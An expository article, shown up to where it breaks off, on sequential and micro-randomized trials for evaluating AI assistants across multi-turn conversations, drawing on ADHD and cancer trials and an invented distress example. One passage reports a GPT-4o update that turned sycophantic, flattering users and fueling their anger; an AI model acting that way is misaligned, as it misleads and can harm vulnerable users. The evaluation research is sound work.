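# Sequential Randomized Trials for Testing How AI Assistants Handle Multi-Turn Conversations

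## What a strategy for a conversation is, and what a trial of one compares

A sequential randomized trial randomly assigns the same participant to a treatment more than once, so that researchers can learn how to choose each next step based on the participant's response. Medical researchers developed these trials for long illnesses, in which a doctor adjusts treatment over months. AI assistants such as ChatGPT pose the same kind of problem over a much shorter time, because each reply affects what the user writes next, and the assistant must then reply to that. Developers mostly test assistants by scoring single replies or comparing two versions of a product across large groups of users. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial that re-randomized an assistant's replies to real people in risky conversations. The methods and most of the results come from medicine, health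 apps and AI systems working on test tasks.

Suppose a student tells an assistant that she cannot concentrate and dreads an exam. After the assistant replies, she adds that she has hardly slept for three nights and no longer answers her friends. In her third message, she writes that everyone would be better off without her. In each reply, the assistant could do at least four things. It could validate, which means acknowledging her feelings without trying to direct her. It could question, asking what she means or whether she is thinking of hurting herself. It could suggest help, such as a counselor or a crisis line, or it could hand the conversation over to a trained person. Warm validation is easy to defend after the first message but much harder after the third. The first reply may also have influenced the third message.

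### The parts of a conversation

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to train assistants for long collaborations, divides conversations the same way. A *decision point* is a moment at which a trial may randomize what the assistant does next, and the *options* are the ways of responding among which it randomizes. Decision points need not coincide with turns. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a psychotherapy class in which students practiced on an AI tool, with one decision point per practice session. The system drew one of four review activities, each with probability 25%, and did not change the tool's replies.

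The *history* is everything said and done before a given reply, including earlier randomized choices. Write $A_t$ for the option at decision point $t$, and $X_t$ for everything new since the previous choice: the assistant's actual words, the user's answer, any measurement of the user's state. The history is then

$$H_t = (X_1, A_1, X_2, A_2, \dots, A_{t-1}, X_t).$$

An *assistant strategy* is a set of rules $d = (d_1, d_2, \dots, d_T)$, in which each rule $d_t$ takes the history $H_t$ and returns an option. *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies* (Murphy, 2005) defines a medical strategy in nearly the same way, as a sequence of decision rules, one per treatment decision. For the student, one strategy might be to validate first, ask a direct question if her next message is no calmer, and hand over if her answer mentions self-harm. The measurement that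 determines which option the rule returns is the *tailoring variable*, which here is whether she has calmed down.

A strategy is therefore a conditional plan, and two students under the same strategy can receive different replies. As *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* points out, a trial that randomizes people to fixed sequences of treatment compares those sequences but does not test strategies. Doctors may also have good evidence for each treatment in a plan but none for the plan as a whole. The same could easily be true of an assistant whose developer has checked its empathy, questions and referrals only separately.

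A *proximal outcome* follows soon after a decision point, such as the distress in the student's next message. A *distal outcome* comes long after, such as her wellbeing a month later. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, treat the first as a step on a hypothesized causal path to the second. For example, a phone prompt gets someone to walk that afternoon, and many such walks make them more active in the long run. The path is less certain for the student, because a calmer message may mean that she feels understood or that she has given up trying to explain.

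### Potential outcomes, and what randomization buys

Saying that one reply was better than another means comparing two futures, only one of which happens. Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*. Let $Y(a_1, a_2, a_3)$ be the student's wellbeing in a month if the assistant used option $a_1$ after her first message, $a_2$ after her second and $a_3$ after her third. With four options each time, there are 64 such quantities, and we can observe only one of them. Even if the second and third rules of a strategy depend only on whether the latest message was calmer than the one before, there are $4 \times 16 \times 16 = 1{,}024$ possible strategies.

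With a simulated user (a language model instructed to play a person), a researcher can return to an earlier point in the conversation, try a different reply, and see what follows. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to train emotional-support assistants. However, these replays show how the simulator behaves, and a researcher can't return the real student to an earlier point in the conversation.

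So a trial settles for averages. Let $Y(d)$ be a person's outcome if the assistant follows strategy $d$ throughout, and let a coin toss assign each user to $d$ or to a rival $d'$, with $Z$ recording the result. Then

$$E[Y \mid Z=d] = E[Y(d) \mid Z=d] = E[Y(d)].$$

The first step is *consistency*, meaning that people assigned to $d$ show the outcome they would have under $d$, which requires that $d$ means the same thing for everyone. The second step relies on randomization. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on anything about the users, those assigned to $d$ are on average like everybody else in sleeplessness, stubbornness, and anything nobody measured. The same is true for $d'$, so the difference between the two group means estimates $E[Y(d) - Y(d')]$, the average effect. Without randomization, an assistant would mostly hand over the users who sounded worst, and those users might well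 be worse off a month later even if the handover had helped all of them.

In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) describe a hypothetical experiment on political talk in which a therapist and an internet troll are both randomly assigned to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist soon makes the exchange civil again, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange gets worse. Comparing the uncivil group with a civil one identifies the effect of deploying that chatbot, but not the effect of having an uncivil conversation, because the participants helped write the conversations. Likewise, sorting the transcripts of a trial that assigns strategies is not enough to establish what a dark conversation does to a student.

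### Three conditions

Randomizing within the conversation tests individual replies more directly. Connecting the data to the potential outcomes then requires three conditions besides consistency. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) sets them out for medical treatment, and they also apply to conversations.

*Sequential ignorability* means that, among users with the same history, the choice of the next option is unrelated to how those users would fare under any option:

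$$A_t \perp \{\text{all potential outcomes}\} \mid H_t.$$

When a computer draws the option with probabilities that depend only on the recorded history, the option is unconfounded given that history, by construction. Fresh and Shin still call it a strong assumption that conditioning on the history removes all confounding, even after turn-level randomization. Their caution seems right for the tone and wording of a reply, which vary with the user's own words, but excessive for the option itself, since the computer drew it.

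*Positivity* means that every option under comparison has some chance of coming up at every history where a strategy would call for it:

$$P(A_t = a \mid H_t = h) > 0.$$

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which randomizes interventions in the work of AI agents on benchmark tasks, sets this probability to one half at every eligible point. A point is *eligible* if randomization there is both permitted and possible. Qian and colleagues give the example of an app that should never prompt somebody who is driving. The trial does not randomize at those times, so its data cannot show whether prompting drivers works. Likewise, if a protocol always hands the student over once she states an intention to kill herself, the trial can compare strategies that differ before that moment, but it cannot show whether a handover then works better than a question. Long histories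 are also nearly unique, as Fresh and Shin observe, so the data may contain no two comparable conversations even when the design gives each option a positive probability. Researchers then have to average over histories or group them by a coarse summary, such as rising or falling distress.

*No interference between users* means that one person's outcome does not depend on the options that other people received. With $\mathbf{a}_i$ for the whole sequence of options given to user $i$,

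$$Y_i(\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_n) = Y_i(\mathbf{a}_i).$$

Randomization does not guarantee that one participant's treatment leaves other participants' outcomes unchanged. Vaccination is the standard counterexample in medicine, since my neighbor's injection protects me. For assistants, Fresh and Shin point to systems that developers update during a study, that carry memory from one conversation into others, or that draw on a shared store of retrieved material. For example, a chatbot might learn from early participants which arguments work and use them on later ones. Freezing the model for the length of the trial would remove much of the problem. Memory that the assistant keeps about a single student affects nobody else, so it counts as part of her history.

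### What a benchmark and an A/B test measure

A single-turn benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. A prompt may contain earlier messages, but somebody wrote them in advance, and no user responds to what the assistant produces. The score is an average rating over histories that the benchmark's designer picked. It doesn't measure what a user would say next, or how often the assistant's own earlier replies would have led to such a history. Benchmarks with simulated users run the whole exchange, but Sawarni and colleagues note that watching an agent's runs can at best suggest where to intervene. The runs alone are not enough to determine whether intervening there would have helped, because that is a causal question.

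In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users the current version of a product and others a new one, then compares the two groups. For an assistant, this is a randomized trial of two whole strategies, and it identifies the average difference between them on whatever outcome the company records. The choice of outcome is often the test's main weakness. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days after the release was complete, because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and fueling their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the A/B test had looked good on its metrics, which were thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences between replies, and patterns of use. The company launched the update even though some expert testers had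 felt that something was slightly off. An earlier company statement, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that OpenAI "focused too much on short-term feedback" and took too little account of how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

Randomizing whole users might still have caught the harm in that episode if OpenAI had measured wellbeing a month later in enough people. *MCMTC* (Nahum-Shani, Dziak and Wetter, 2022), a guide to choosing among trial designs, recommends a two-arm trial when the parts of an intervention are already settled and the open question is whether the package works. But if version B does better than version A, the trial does not show which of B's replies made the difference, or whether B's opening followed by A's later referrals would have done better than either.

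### Why the best reply each time can make a worse conversation

It is tempting to find the best reply to each message separately and string the winners together. Murphy's paper argued for sequential trials because that procedure can fail. The reason is *delayed effects*: what a treatment does now can change what later treatments are able to do. Take two decision points. The first option of the best strategy is the one that solves

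$$\max_{a_1} E\Big[\max_{a_2} E[Y \mid H_2, a_2] \,\Big|\, H_1, a_1\Big].$$

In the formula, the value of a first option is the final outcome it leads to when the best second option follows, averaged over the responses the first option tends to produce. The early response counts only as a step toward the final outcome, so the option that yields the best early response may not be the best first option.

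Murphy's running example is treatment for alcohol dependence. Patients who begin with cognitive behavioral therapy may learn how to use counseling, so that telephone counseling afterwards helps them more than monitoring does. Patients who begin with medication would not have learned this, so the counseling would add nothing for them. Therapy could then be the better start even if both treatments have the same early success rate. Selection can also make the best next step depend on the first treatment, because people who fail to respond to a good first treatment differ from those who fail to respond to a poor one. Murphy gives a numerical example of this.

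In the student's conversation, validation might well produce the calmest second message. A question might upset her a little but lead her to mention her sleepless nights a turn sooner, when she would still welcome a suggestion of help. It might also come too early and make her close the window. We cannot tell from scores for the first reply which of these the question would do.

Combining separate experiments, one per decision, generally doesn't help either. A trial of first treatments followed by standard care finds the best first treatment when standard care follows, but a different one may be best when something better can follow. Murphy mentions an exception from medical decision analysis. Researchers can combine results from several experiments if the early decisions are diagnostic tests that only reveal information and the process satisfies certain assumptions about memory. A clarifying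 question resembles such a test, but asking someone whether they want to die can also affect them, so the exception probably does not cover it.

A two-arm trial with a late outcome detects the net result of delayed effects, but it cannot trace them to an interaction between an earlier choice and a later one. *A case study of SMART attributes* slightly overstates this limit when it claims that trials of a single decision time cannot detect delayed effects.

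For AI assistants, the best direct evidence comes from ordinary tasks. Wu and colleagues argue that high rewards at every turn may not produce a good conversation. In their example, a user wants an engaging article, and an assistant that drafts a fine conclusion on request may serve the user worse than one that first asks whether the conclusion should keep the tone of the introduction. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with rewards based partly on how a simulated conversation continued after each reply. Its accuracy in conversations about hard mathematics problems was 16.5%, compared with 12.5% for the untrained model prompted to ask more questions, but this comparison does not separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of training. A comparison on document editing is more informative. Rewards that took the next one to three turns into account led to better documents, with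 less text to read, than rewards based only on the immediate reply. In a study of 201 crowdworkers who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the new model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. None of the tasks involved distress, so the finding supports the form of Murphy's argument but does not show how large any delayed effect on a troubled user would be.

Delayed effects also complicate any claim about a single reply, because its effect depends on what the assistant does afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define the effect of one intervention separately for the case in which later interventions remain random and the case in which none follow. They warn that the effects of single interventions do not generally add up to the value of a whole policy. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* notes that the change from one message to the next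 is easy to attribute to a reply but can miss slow changes in the user, while measuring over a long horizon captures those changes but also includes the influence of every later reply.

Medicine offers two designs, one for each side of this dilemma. A sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART) randomizes each participant at a few stages, and the options at later stages depend on the participant's earlier response. Researchers usually use it to evaluate whole strategies by a distal outcome. A micro-randomized trial (MRT) randomizes each participant at many decision points, sometimes hundreds, and is usually used to evaluate single options by a proximal outcome.

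## Randomizing in stages: the sequential multiple assignment trial

A two-stage SMART begins like any other randomized trial, with a computer randomly assigning each participant a first option. After a set time, the researchers measure the tailoring variable, which in medicine is usually whether the patient has responded to the first treatment. The computer then randomizes some or all participants again, among options that may depend on that measurement. At the end, the researchers measure the distal outcome in everyone, including those randomized only once. More than two stages are possible but rare. Petrakos, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-based Power Analysis for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, point out that each extra stage multiplies the possible paths through the trial and leaves fewer participants on each.

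An *embedded strategy* combines one first option with a rule for the second stage, and a participant counts as having followed it if both draws match it. The number of embedded strategies depends on whom the trial re-randomizes. With two options per draw, *Sample size considerations for comparing dynamic treatment regimens* (Seewald, Kidwell and colleagues, 2018) counts eight if the trial re-randomizes everybody, with separate options for responders and non-responders. There are four if it re-randomizes only the non-responders, which is perhaps the most common design, and three if it re-randomizes only the non-responders to one of the two first treatments.

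Murphy recommends a crude tailoring variable, often just yes or no, that restricts the options only where ethics, science or practicality demands. Researchers should record everything else about the patient without acting on it. If a trial of an assistant offered one pair of second options to users who ignored its first question and another pair to users who answered, it could only compare strategies that treat those users differently, even if the distinction between the groups turned out not to matter.

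At each randomization, the options must also be equally desirable given the patient's history so far, and every embedded strategy must be one that doctors would actually carry out (Thall, 2014, *SMART Design, Conduct, and Analysis in Oncology*). For esophageal cancer, Thall counts 288 theoretically possible combinations of chemotherapy, radiation and surgery, of which doctors at one hospital had used about 80. Those doctors follow established rules for each choice and consider it unethical or unworkable to randomize, which rules out a SMART there despite the many combinations to compare.

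The statisticians Lavori and Dawson proposed trials of this type in 2000. Murphy's paper, which credits them, gave the argument from delayed effects, a simple analysis and a sample-size formula. Doctors had started re-randomizing patients before much theory existed. Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues, in *Experimental Design and Primary Data Analysis Methods for Comparing Adaptive Interventions*, list as precursors a leukemia trial published in 1995 and STAR\*D, a large trial of depression treatments. In December 1998, Thall and the oncologist Randy Millikan began what Thall calls the first SMART in oncology. It assigned 150 men with advanced prostate cancer to one of four chemotherapy combinations, and re-randomized a man to a different one if the first failed.

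### Medication or behavioral treatment first

Doctors treat attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children with stimulant medication, behavioral treatment, or both, and professional bodies have disagreed about which should come first. Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues (2016), in *Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD*, tested the order in a SMART that lasted one school year. They randomized 152 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 146 completed the study.

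Half of the children began with a low dose of the stimulant methylphenidate during school hours. The other half began with a modest behavioral program, in which parents attended eight group training sessions and teachers filled in a daily report card that the parents rewarded at home. After eight weeks, and monthly after that, the team assessed whether each child needed more treatment. At school, a child normally qualified if the teacher reported continuing impairment and the child met fewer than 75% of the agreed behavioral goals. Two clinicians who did not know the child's first treatment also had to agree. The second draw then assigned the child either to more of the first treatment or to have the other one added. Children who were doing well stayed on their first treatment, but any who got worse in the spring entered the second draw then.

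Medication looked better at first. At school, 47% of the children who began with medication needed additional treatment during the year, compared with 67% of those who began with the behavioral program. But by the end, the children who had started with the behavioral program were breaking fewer classroom rules, averaging 8.4 violations per hour compared with 12.6 among those who had started on medication. These averages include every child in each group, regardless of what came second. More children in the behavioral group received a second treatment because more needed one, and this may have contributed to the group's better result. That is a legitimate part of the effect of starting with the behavioral program, but it means the result doesn't show how well eight parent training sessions work by themselves.

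The four embedded strategies came out as follows.

| Strategy | Rule violations per hour | Disciplinary events outside class, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral program, then a more intensive one if needed | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Behavioral program, then add medication if needed | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| Medication, then a higher dose if needed | 12.7 | 1.9 |
| Medication, then add the behavioral program if needed | 14.3 | 5.5 |

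Pelham and colleagues call the second strategy the best overall because it did best on most of the measures. But the first strategy did better on rule violations, the main outcome they had chosen in advance, by a margin at the edge of statistical significance. The choice between those two therefore depends on which outcomes a school cares about. The comparison between the second strategy and the last is much clearer, although they differ only in the order of the same two treatments.

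Parents' attendance probably explains part of this. Among families who started with parent training, 69% attended enough sessions to count as properly treated, compared with 11% of those who began with medication and were later randomly assigned to parent training. In that later group, 60% attended no sessions. Medication may have made the training seem less worthwhile. However, the later group included only 35 families, all with a child for whom medication had not been enough, while the 69% figure covers nearly all the families who began with training. Some of the gap could therefore reflect differences between the two groups of families.

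A separate trial of second treatments would have recruited children for whom a low dose of medication was not enough. It would probably have found that a higher dose does better than parent training, since every measure favored the higher dose in this group. Raising the dose would have been reasonable advice for those children, but the trial would have given no reason to start with a different treatment.

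### An invented trial with 2,000 users

The same reversal can occur in a conversation, as in this example with invented numbers. Two thousand users write to an assistant in some distress, and a computer randomly assigns half of them to V, in which the assistant validates their feelings, and half to Q, in which it gently asks a question. The tailoring variable is whether the user's next message is calmer. If it is, the user has settled and the conversation continues as usual. If not, a second random draw assigns the user to c, in which the assistant continues as before, or to h, in which it offers a conversation with a human. Four weeks later the researchers ask all the users how they are. In V, 70% of users settle, compared with 60% in Q. For simplicity, assume there are no errors in judging who has settled.

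| Group | Users | Share well at four weeks | Number well |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, settled | 700 | 0.60 | 420 |
| V, unsettled, then c | 150 | 0.30 | 45 |
| V, unsettled, then h | 150 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Q, settled | 600 | 0.70 | 420 |
| Q, unsettled, then c | 200 | 0.45 | 90 |
| Q, unsettled, then h | 200 | 0.65 | 130 |

The trial contains four embedded strategies. V-h, for example, means "validate, and offer a human if the user has not settled". The score of a strategy is the share of all users who would be well at four weeks if everybody received it:

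$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{V-c}: &\quad 0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.51\\
\text{V-h}: &\quad 0.7 \times 0.60 + 0.3 \times 0.50 = 0.57\\
\text{Q-c}: &\quad 0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.60\\
\text{Q-h}: &\quad 0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.68
\end{aligned}
$$

A developer who looked only at the next message would choose V, which is ahead by ten percentage points. But at four weeks, both V strategies do worse than either Q strategy.

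Thall gives a similar toy example from cancer treatment that includes a reason for the reversal. Treatment *a* produces a response in 60% of patients and treatment *b* in 50%. If the first treatment fails, doctors try *c*, which works in 50% of the patients who had *b* but only 10% of those who had *a*, because *a* has weakened them. Starting with *a* succeeds in $0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.10 = 0.64$ of patients, and starting with *b* in $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.75$. Thall adds that many oncologists make the mistake of starting with a treatment like *a*.

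In the table, settled users did better after Q (0.70) than after V (0.60), but this may be because the two groups contain different kinds of people. V settled more users, perhaps including some fragile ones whom a question would have left unsettled. The strategy scores avoid this problem because each covers everyone who was assigned a given first option.

### Recovering a strategy's score from the data

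The score of V-h is 0.57, but averaging the outcomes of all the trial users whose draws agree with V-h gives 0.582. These 850 users are the 700 who settled after V and the 150 who did not settle and then drew h, and 495 of them are well.

The average is too high because settled users make up 82% of the 850, although V settles only 70%. All of the settled users remained in the group, while the second draw sent half of the unsettled ones to c. Nahum-Shani and colleagues correct this by weighting each person by the inverse of the probability of the draws that they received. A settled user went through one draw with probability ½ and gets weight 2. An unsettled user went through two such draws and gets weight 4, which makes up for the similar user who went to c. In general, for strategy $d$,

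$$
\hat\mu_d = \frac{\sum_i W_i Y_i}{\sum_i W_i}, \qquad
W_i = \frac{1\{\text{user } i\text{'s draws agree with } d\}}{P(\text{user } i\text{'s draws})},
$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if user $i$ is well and 0 otherwise. For V-h this gives

$$
\hat\mu_{\text{V-h}} = \frac{2 \times 420 + 4 \times 75}{2 \times 700 + 4 \times 150} = \frac{1{,}140}{2{,}000} = 0.57.
$$

The researchers know the weights exactly because they set the randomization probabilities themselves. With observational data, they would have to estimate the weights and hope that they had not left out any relevant variables.

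The 700 users who settled after V also count toward V-c, since the two strategies treat them identically. To estimate all four scores in a single regression, Nahum-Shani and colleagues enter each settled person twice, once under each of the two strategies that person fits. They use robust standard errors to account for the duplication and for chance variation from trial to trial in the number of people with each weight. Pelham and colleagues analyzed the ADHD strategies this way, with the same weights of 2 and 4.

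### Q-learning

The four embedded strategies use only one piece of information, whether the user has settled. A better rule might also take into account how distressed the second message was, or whether the user had answered the assistant's question. Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Watkins introduced in 1989, looks for such rules. The Q stands for the quality of an option. Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues, in *Q-Learning*, apply the method to SMARTs with ordinary regressions, working backwards from the last decision:

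$$
Q_2(H_2, a_2) = E[Y \mid H_2, A_2 = a_2], \qquad
Q_1(H_1, a_1) = E\Big[\max_{a_2} Q_2(H_2, a_2) \,\Big|\, H_1, A_1 = a_1\Big].
$$

In the invented trial, the first regression uses the 700 unsettled users and predicts their outcome from the options they drew and anything else recorded before the second draw. Code h as $+1$ and c as $-1$. The part of the regression that decides between them has the form

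$$
(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 A_1 + \alpha_3 O_2)\,A_2,
$$

where $A_1$ is the first option and $O_2$ is, say, the level of distress in the second message. The rule is to offer a human when the bracket is positive and to continue when it is negative. In these data h is 20 points better after either first option, so if distress makes no difference the bracket is always 0.10 and the rule always picks h.

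The next step gives each unsettled user the outcome the regression predicts under the better option, even if that user drew c. This predicted outcome is 0.50 after V and 0.65 after Q. Settled users keep their own outcomes. A second regression then compares the two first-stage options on these values and gives 0.57 for V and 0.68 for Q. The method therefore chooses Q followed by h, the best of the embedded strategies. With more measurements in the regressions, it could choose a rule that no embedded strategy contains.

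The term $\alpha_2 A_1$ lets the best second option depend on the first, and it belongs in the regression even when nobody can think of a reason for that dependence. Murphy shows why with an example about patients who drink. Half of them lead orderly lives and half lead chaotic ones, but nobody records which. Among patients whose first treatment has failed, orderly patients are abstinent on 30% of days if their treatment is stepped up and 20% if it is switched. Chaotic patients are abstinent on 10% of days if it is stepped up and 15% if it is switched. These figures are the same after either first treatment. However, 30% of both kinds of patient fail to respond to medication, while 10% of orderly patients and 50% of chaotic ones fail to respond to therapy. The patients who don't respond to medication are therefore an even mix, and stepping up works better on average (20.0% against 17.5%).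 Those who don't respond to therapy are mostly chaotic, and switching works better (15.8% against 13.3%). For the same reason, users who remain distressed after a gentle question may need something different from those who remain distressed after validation.

In the ADHD trial, Q-learning identified adherence as a possible tailoring variable. According to Nahum-Shani and colleagues, children who had not responded to their first treatment and had not adhered to it did better when the other treatment was added than when the first was intensified. None of the embedded strategies took adherence into account. There were so few of these children that the result is only a hypothesis to test in another trial.

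The method has a statistical weakness at the first stage. The predicted outcome under the better option depends on the absolute value of the bracket, which has a kink at zero. When two second-stage options hardly differ, the usual confidence intervals for the first stage can therefore be wrong, including those from the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on resampled data. Nahum-Shani and colleagues use a corrected bootstrap that shrinks small brackets to zero in each resampled data set. It gave intervals with the right coverage in a wide range of simulations. The quality of the rules also depends on the analyst specifying the regressions correctly.

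### What sets the sample size

A SMART can answer several questions, and each requires a different number of people. Comparing the first options, averaged over whatever followed, is an ordinary two-group comparison, here with 1,000 users on each side. Comparing c with h among unsettled users is another, with 350 on each side. Comparing two strategies that begin differently takes more care. Murphy gives the total number of participants as

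$$
n = 2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\; \tilde N\, \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two strategies that the researchers want to detect, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome among people who follow the same strategy, and the $z$ terms come from the chosen error rate and power. $\tilde N$ is an upper bound equal to the largest weight anyone can have, which is 4 in the invented trial. Detecting the 11 points between V-h and Q-h with 90% power and a 5% error rate would take about 1,600 users.

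This bound is safe but larger than necessary, because it treats everyone as if they had been randomized twice. Seewald and colleagues instead start from the size of a two-arm trial of the same two strategies and multiply it by an inflation factor that depends on the share of responders. They also apply a reduction when the trial measures the outcome repeatedly. In a design like the invented one, if a share $r$ settles and outcomes vary about equally in all groups, the average weight is $2r + 4(1-r) = 4 - 2r$, compared with 2 for everyone in a two-arm trial, so the factor is $2 - r$. With about 65% settling, the design needs about 1,100 users, compared with roughly 800 for a two-arm trial.

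A higher share of settled users thus reduces the number of users needed to compare strategies that begin differently, but it leaves fewer people for the second draw. If V settled 95% of its 1,000 users, only about 25 would go to c and 25 to h. This matters for testing assistants because the second decision is most important in the rare conversations that keep getting worse.

Calculators based on such formulas make assumptions that often don't hold in real trials. According to Petrakos and colleagues, these include equal group sizes and the same response rate after every first treatment. The second assumption is false in both the ADHD trial and the invented one. The formulas also ignore dropout, so researchers usually enlarge the sample by a guessed percentage. Petrakos and colleagues propose simulating the full trial many times, using models fitted to a pilot study. Their simulations gave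 about the same sample size as a standard calculator for large effects, but a different one for small effects.

Few SMARTs are large enough to compare embedded strategies, which is the design's purpose. A 2022 systematic review cited by Petrakos and colleagues found that comparing first treatments was a primary aim of every completed SMART, and that only two also compared embedded strategies. In 96% of published protocols, the sample size was calculated only for comparisons within one stage. For the ADHD trial, Pelham and colleagues likewise planned for 150 children so that they could detect a difference of half a standard deviation between the first treatments. They acknowledge that they had less power to compare the four strategies, and less still to compare second treatments. The trial's ranking of strategies is therefore less certain than its finding about which treatment to start with.

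### Why not assign each user once?

A doctor who re-randomizes a patient after eight weeks has to organize a second draw. Software could carry out all of V-h by itself, so a developer could instead build four versions of the assistant and assign each user to one of them, as in an ordinary A/B test with four arms.

With 2,000 users, each arm would have 500. The estimate for V-h would rest on those 500, whereas in the SMART 850 users have draws that agree with V-h. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, so the 850 are worth somewhat less than they seem:

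$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2} = \frac{2{,}000^2}{700 \times 2^2 + 150 \times 4^2} \approx 769.
$$

That is still half as many again as 500. The standard error of the score for V-h falls from 2.2 percentage points to 1.8.

A trial can achieve this gain without a second draw, however. Nahum-Shani and colleagues observe that assigning people at the outset to the four strategies, each with probability ¼, is equivalent to drawing twice. In the four-arm trial, about 350 users in the V-c arm settle after validation, and the assistant has treated them exactly as it would have under V-h. An analyst can count them toward V-h as well, which again gives 850 users. The sample is 500 only if the analyst compares arm averages and ignores this overlap.

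Ignoring the overlap loses the most precision when two strategies begin the same way. V-h and V-c differ by 6 points, all of which come from the unsettled users. If the analyst compares arm averages, chance differences between the two arms' settled users add noise, and the standard error is 3.1 points. If the analyst counts the same settled users toward both strategies, most of that noise cancels and the standard error is 1.7 points. The developer would probably still doubt whether offering a human helped after the first analysis, but probably not after the second.

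Pooling the settled users requires that the later part of a strategy did not influence the earlier part. In medicine, this could fail if a doctor knew what was coming next. With a language model, it could fail if the developer writes the whole strategy into the model's instructions. An assistant instructed to offer a human later might word its first validating reply differently, so V would no longer be the same option in the two arms. The developer can prevent this by keeping the second option out of the instructions until the second decision point, even if the computer drew it in advance.

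Waiting until the second decision to randomize does have one advantage, which Nahum-Shani and colleagues illustrate with adherence to treatment. By then the researchers know things about the participant that predict the final outcome, and they can balance the groups on them. In the conversation trial, they could randomize mildly and severely distressed users separately, so that h does not by chance receive most of the severe cases. Such an imbalance could matter with 150 users per group, but with thousands it would be small, and adjusting for distress in the analysis would correct for most of it.

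A second possible advantage of drawing at each stage hardly applies to conversations. *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials* (2024) deals with trials that adjust their randomization probabilities as results come in. In these trials, drawing at each stage lets a participant's second draw use results that arrived after the first. Drawing once is simpler, and the paper recommends it when few new data would accumulate before a participant finishes all the stages. In the invented trial, the two draws are a few minutes apart and the outcome takes four weeks, so almost no new results would arrive between draws.

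Single assignment is the better choice when only two strategies remain. Assigning 1,000 users to V-h and 1,000 to Q-h measures the difference between them with a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 in the SMART, which assigns part of its sample to c. Single assignment is also the natural choice when the strategies have no parts in common. Two separately trained models may both validate after the first message, but they will use different words and tones, so data from one model's settled users cannot be used for the other. Finally, single assignment is the right design for confirming a result. Murphy intended SMARTs for developing strategies through a series of trials that each build on the last, after which a conventional randomized trial would compare the resulting strategy with standard care.

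## Randomizing at many moments: the micro-randomized trial

A SMART suits treatments that involve only a few big decisions. An app that might send a message five times a day for six weeks makes 210 decisions about each person. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed randomizing at each of those moments. No trial could compare all the strategies with 210 steps, so a micro-randomized trial (MRT) has a narrower aim. It tests whether sending a message now, rather than staying silent, changes what the person does soon afterwards, and whether that effect depends on the time, the place, or how long the person has had the app.

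An MRT compares different people, and it also compares each person at moments with and without a message. Klasnja and colleagues therefore expected it to need far fewer participants than a traditional factorial experiment, which assigns each person to one combination of components.

### HeartSteps

Their example was HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. One component sends suggestions that fit the moment, such as a walk to the water cooler when the user is at work.

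According to Qian and colleagues, the original idea was to have a decision point every minute of the waking day. But earlier data showed that employed people's step counts varied most around the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner, so the team used those five moments instead. Each participant set the exact times.

At each decision point, the app checked whether the person was eligible. It sent nothing if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving, was already walking, or had been active in the previous 90 seconds. Participants could also switch the suggestions off for up to eight hours. A trial has to determine eligibility before the random draw, or the option drawn could affect which moments count as eligible. Eligibility may still depend on what the person did earlier. In SARA, a trial of ways to keep young people filling in a daily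 survey about substance use, the app randomized a reward (a meme or an animated image) only among those who had just completed the survey.

If the person was eligible, the app picked an option at random. The 2015 plan set the chance of a suggestion at 40% at each point, or about two suggestions a day, to avoid annoying people. In pilot testing, participants missed about one suggestion a day because they had left their phones in a bag or coat pocket. The team raised the chance to 60%, split equally between suggestions to take a short walk and to stand up and move briefly.

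The proximal outcome was the number of steps a wristband counted in the next 30 minutes. Five or even fifteen minutes might not have given people time to act. An hour would have included so much unrelated walking that the effect of a two-minute stretch could have been hidden.

### The causal excursion effect

Let $A_t$ be 1 if the app sends a suggestion at decision point $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the person is eligible, and let $Y_t$ be the proximal outcome. $\bar A_{t-1}$ stands for all the earlier draws, and $S_t$ for whatever part of the history the researchers want to examine, such as the day of the study. The *causal excursion effect* is

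$$
\beta_t(s) = E\big[\,Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, 1) - Y_t(\bar A_{t-1}, 0) \;\big|\; I_t = 1,\ S_t = s\,\big].
$$

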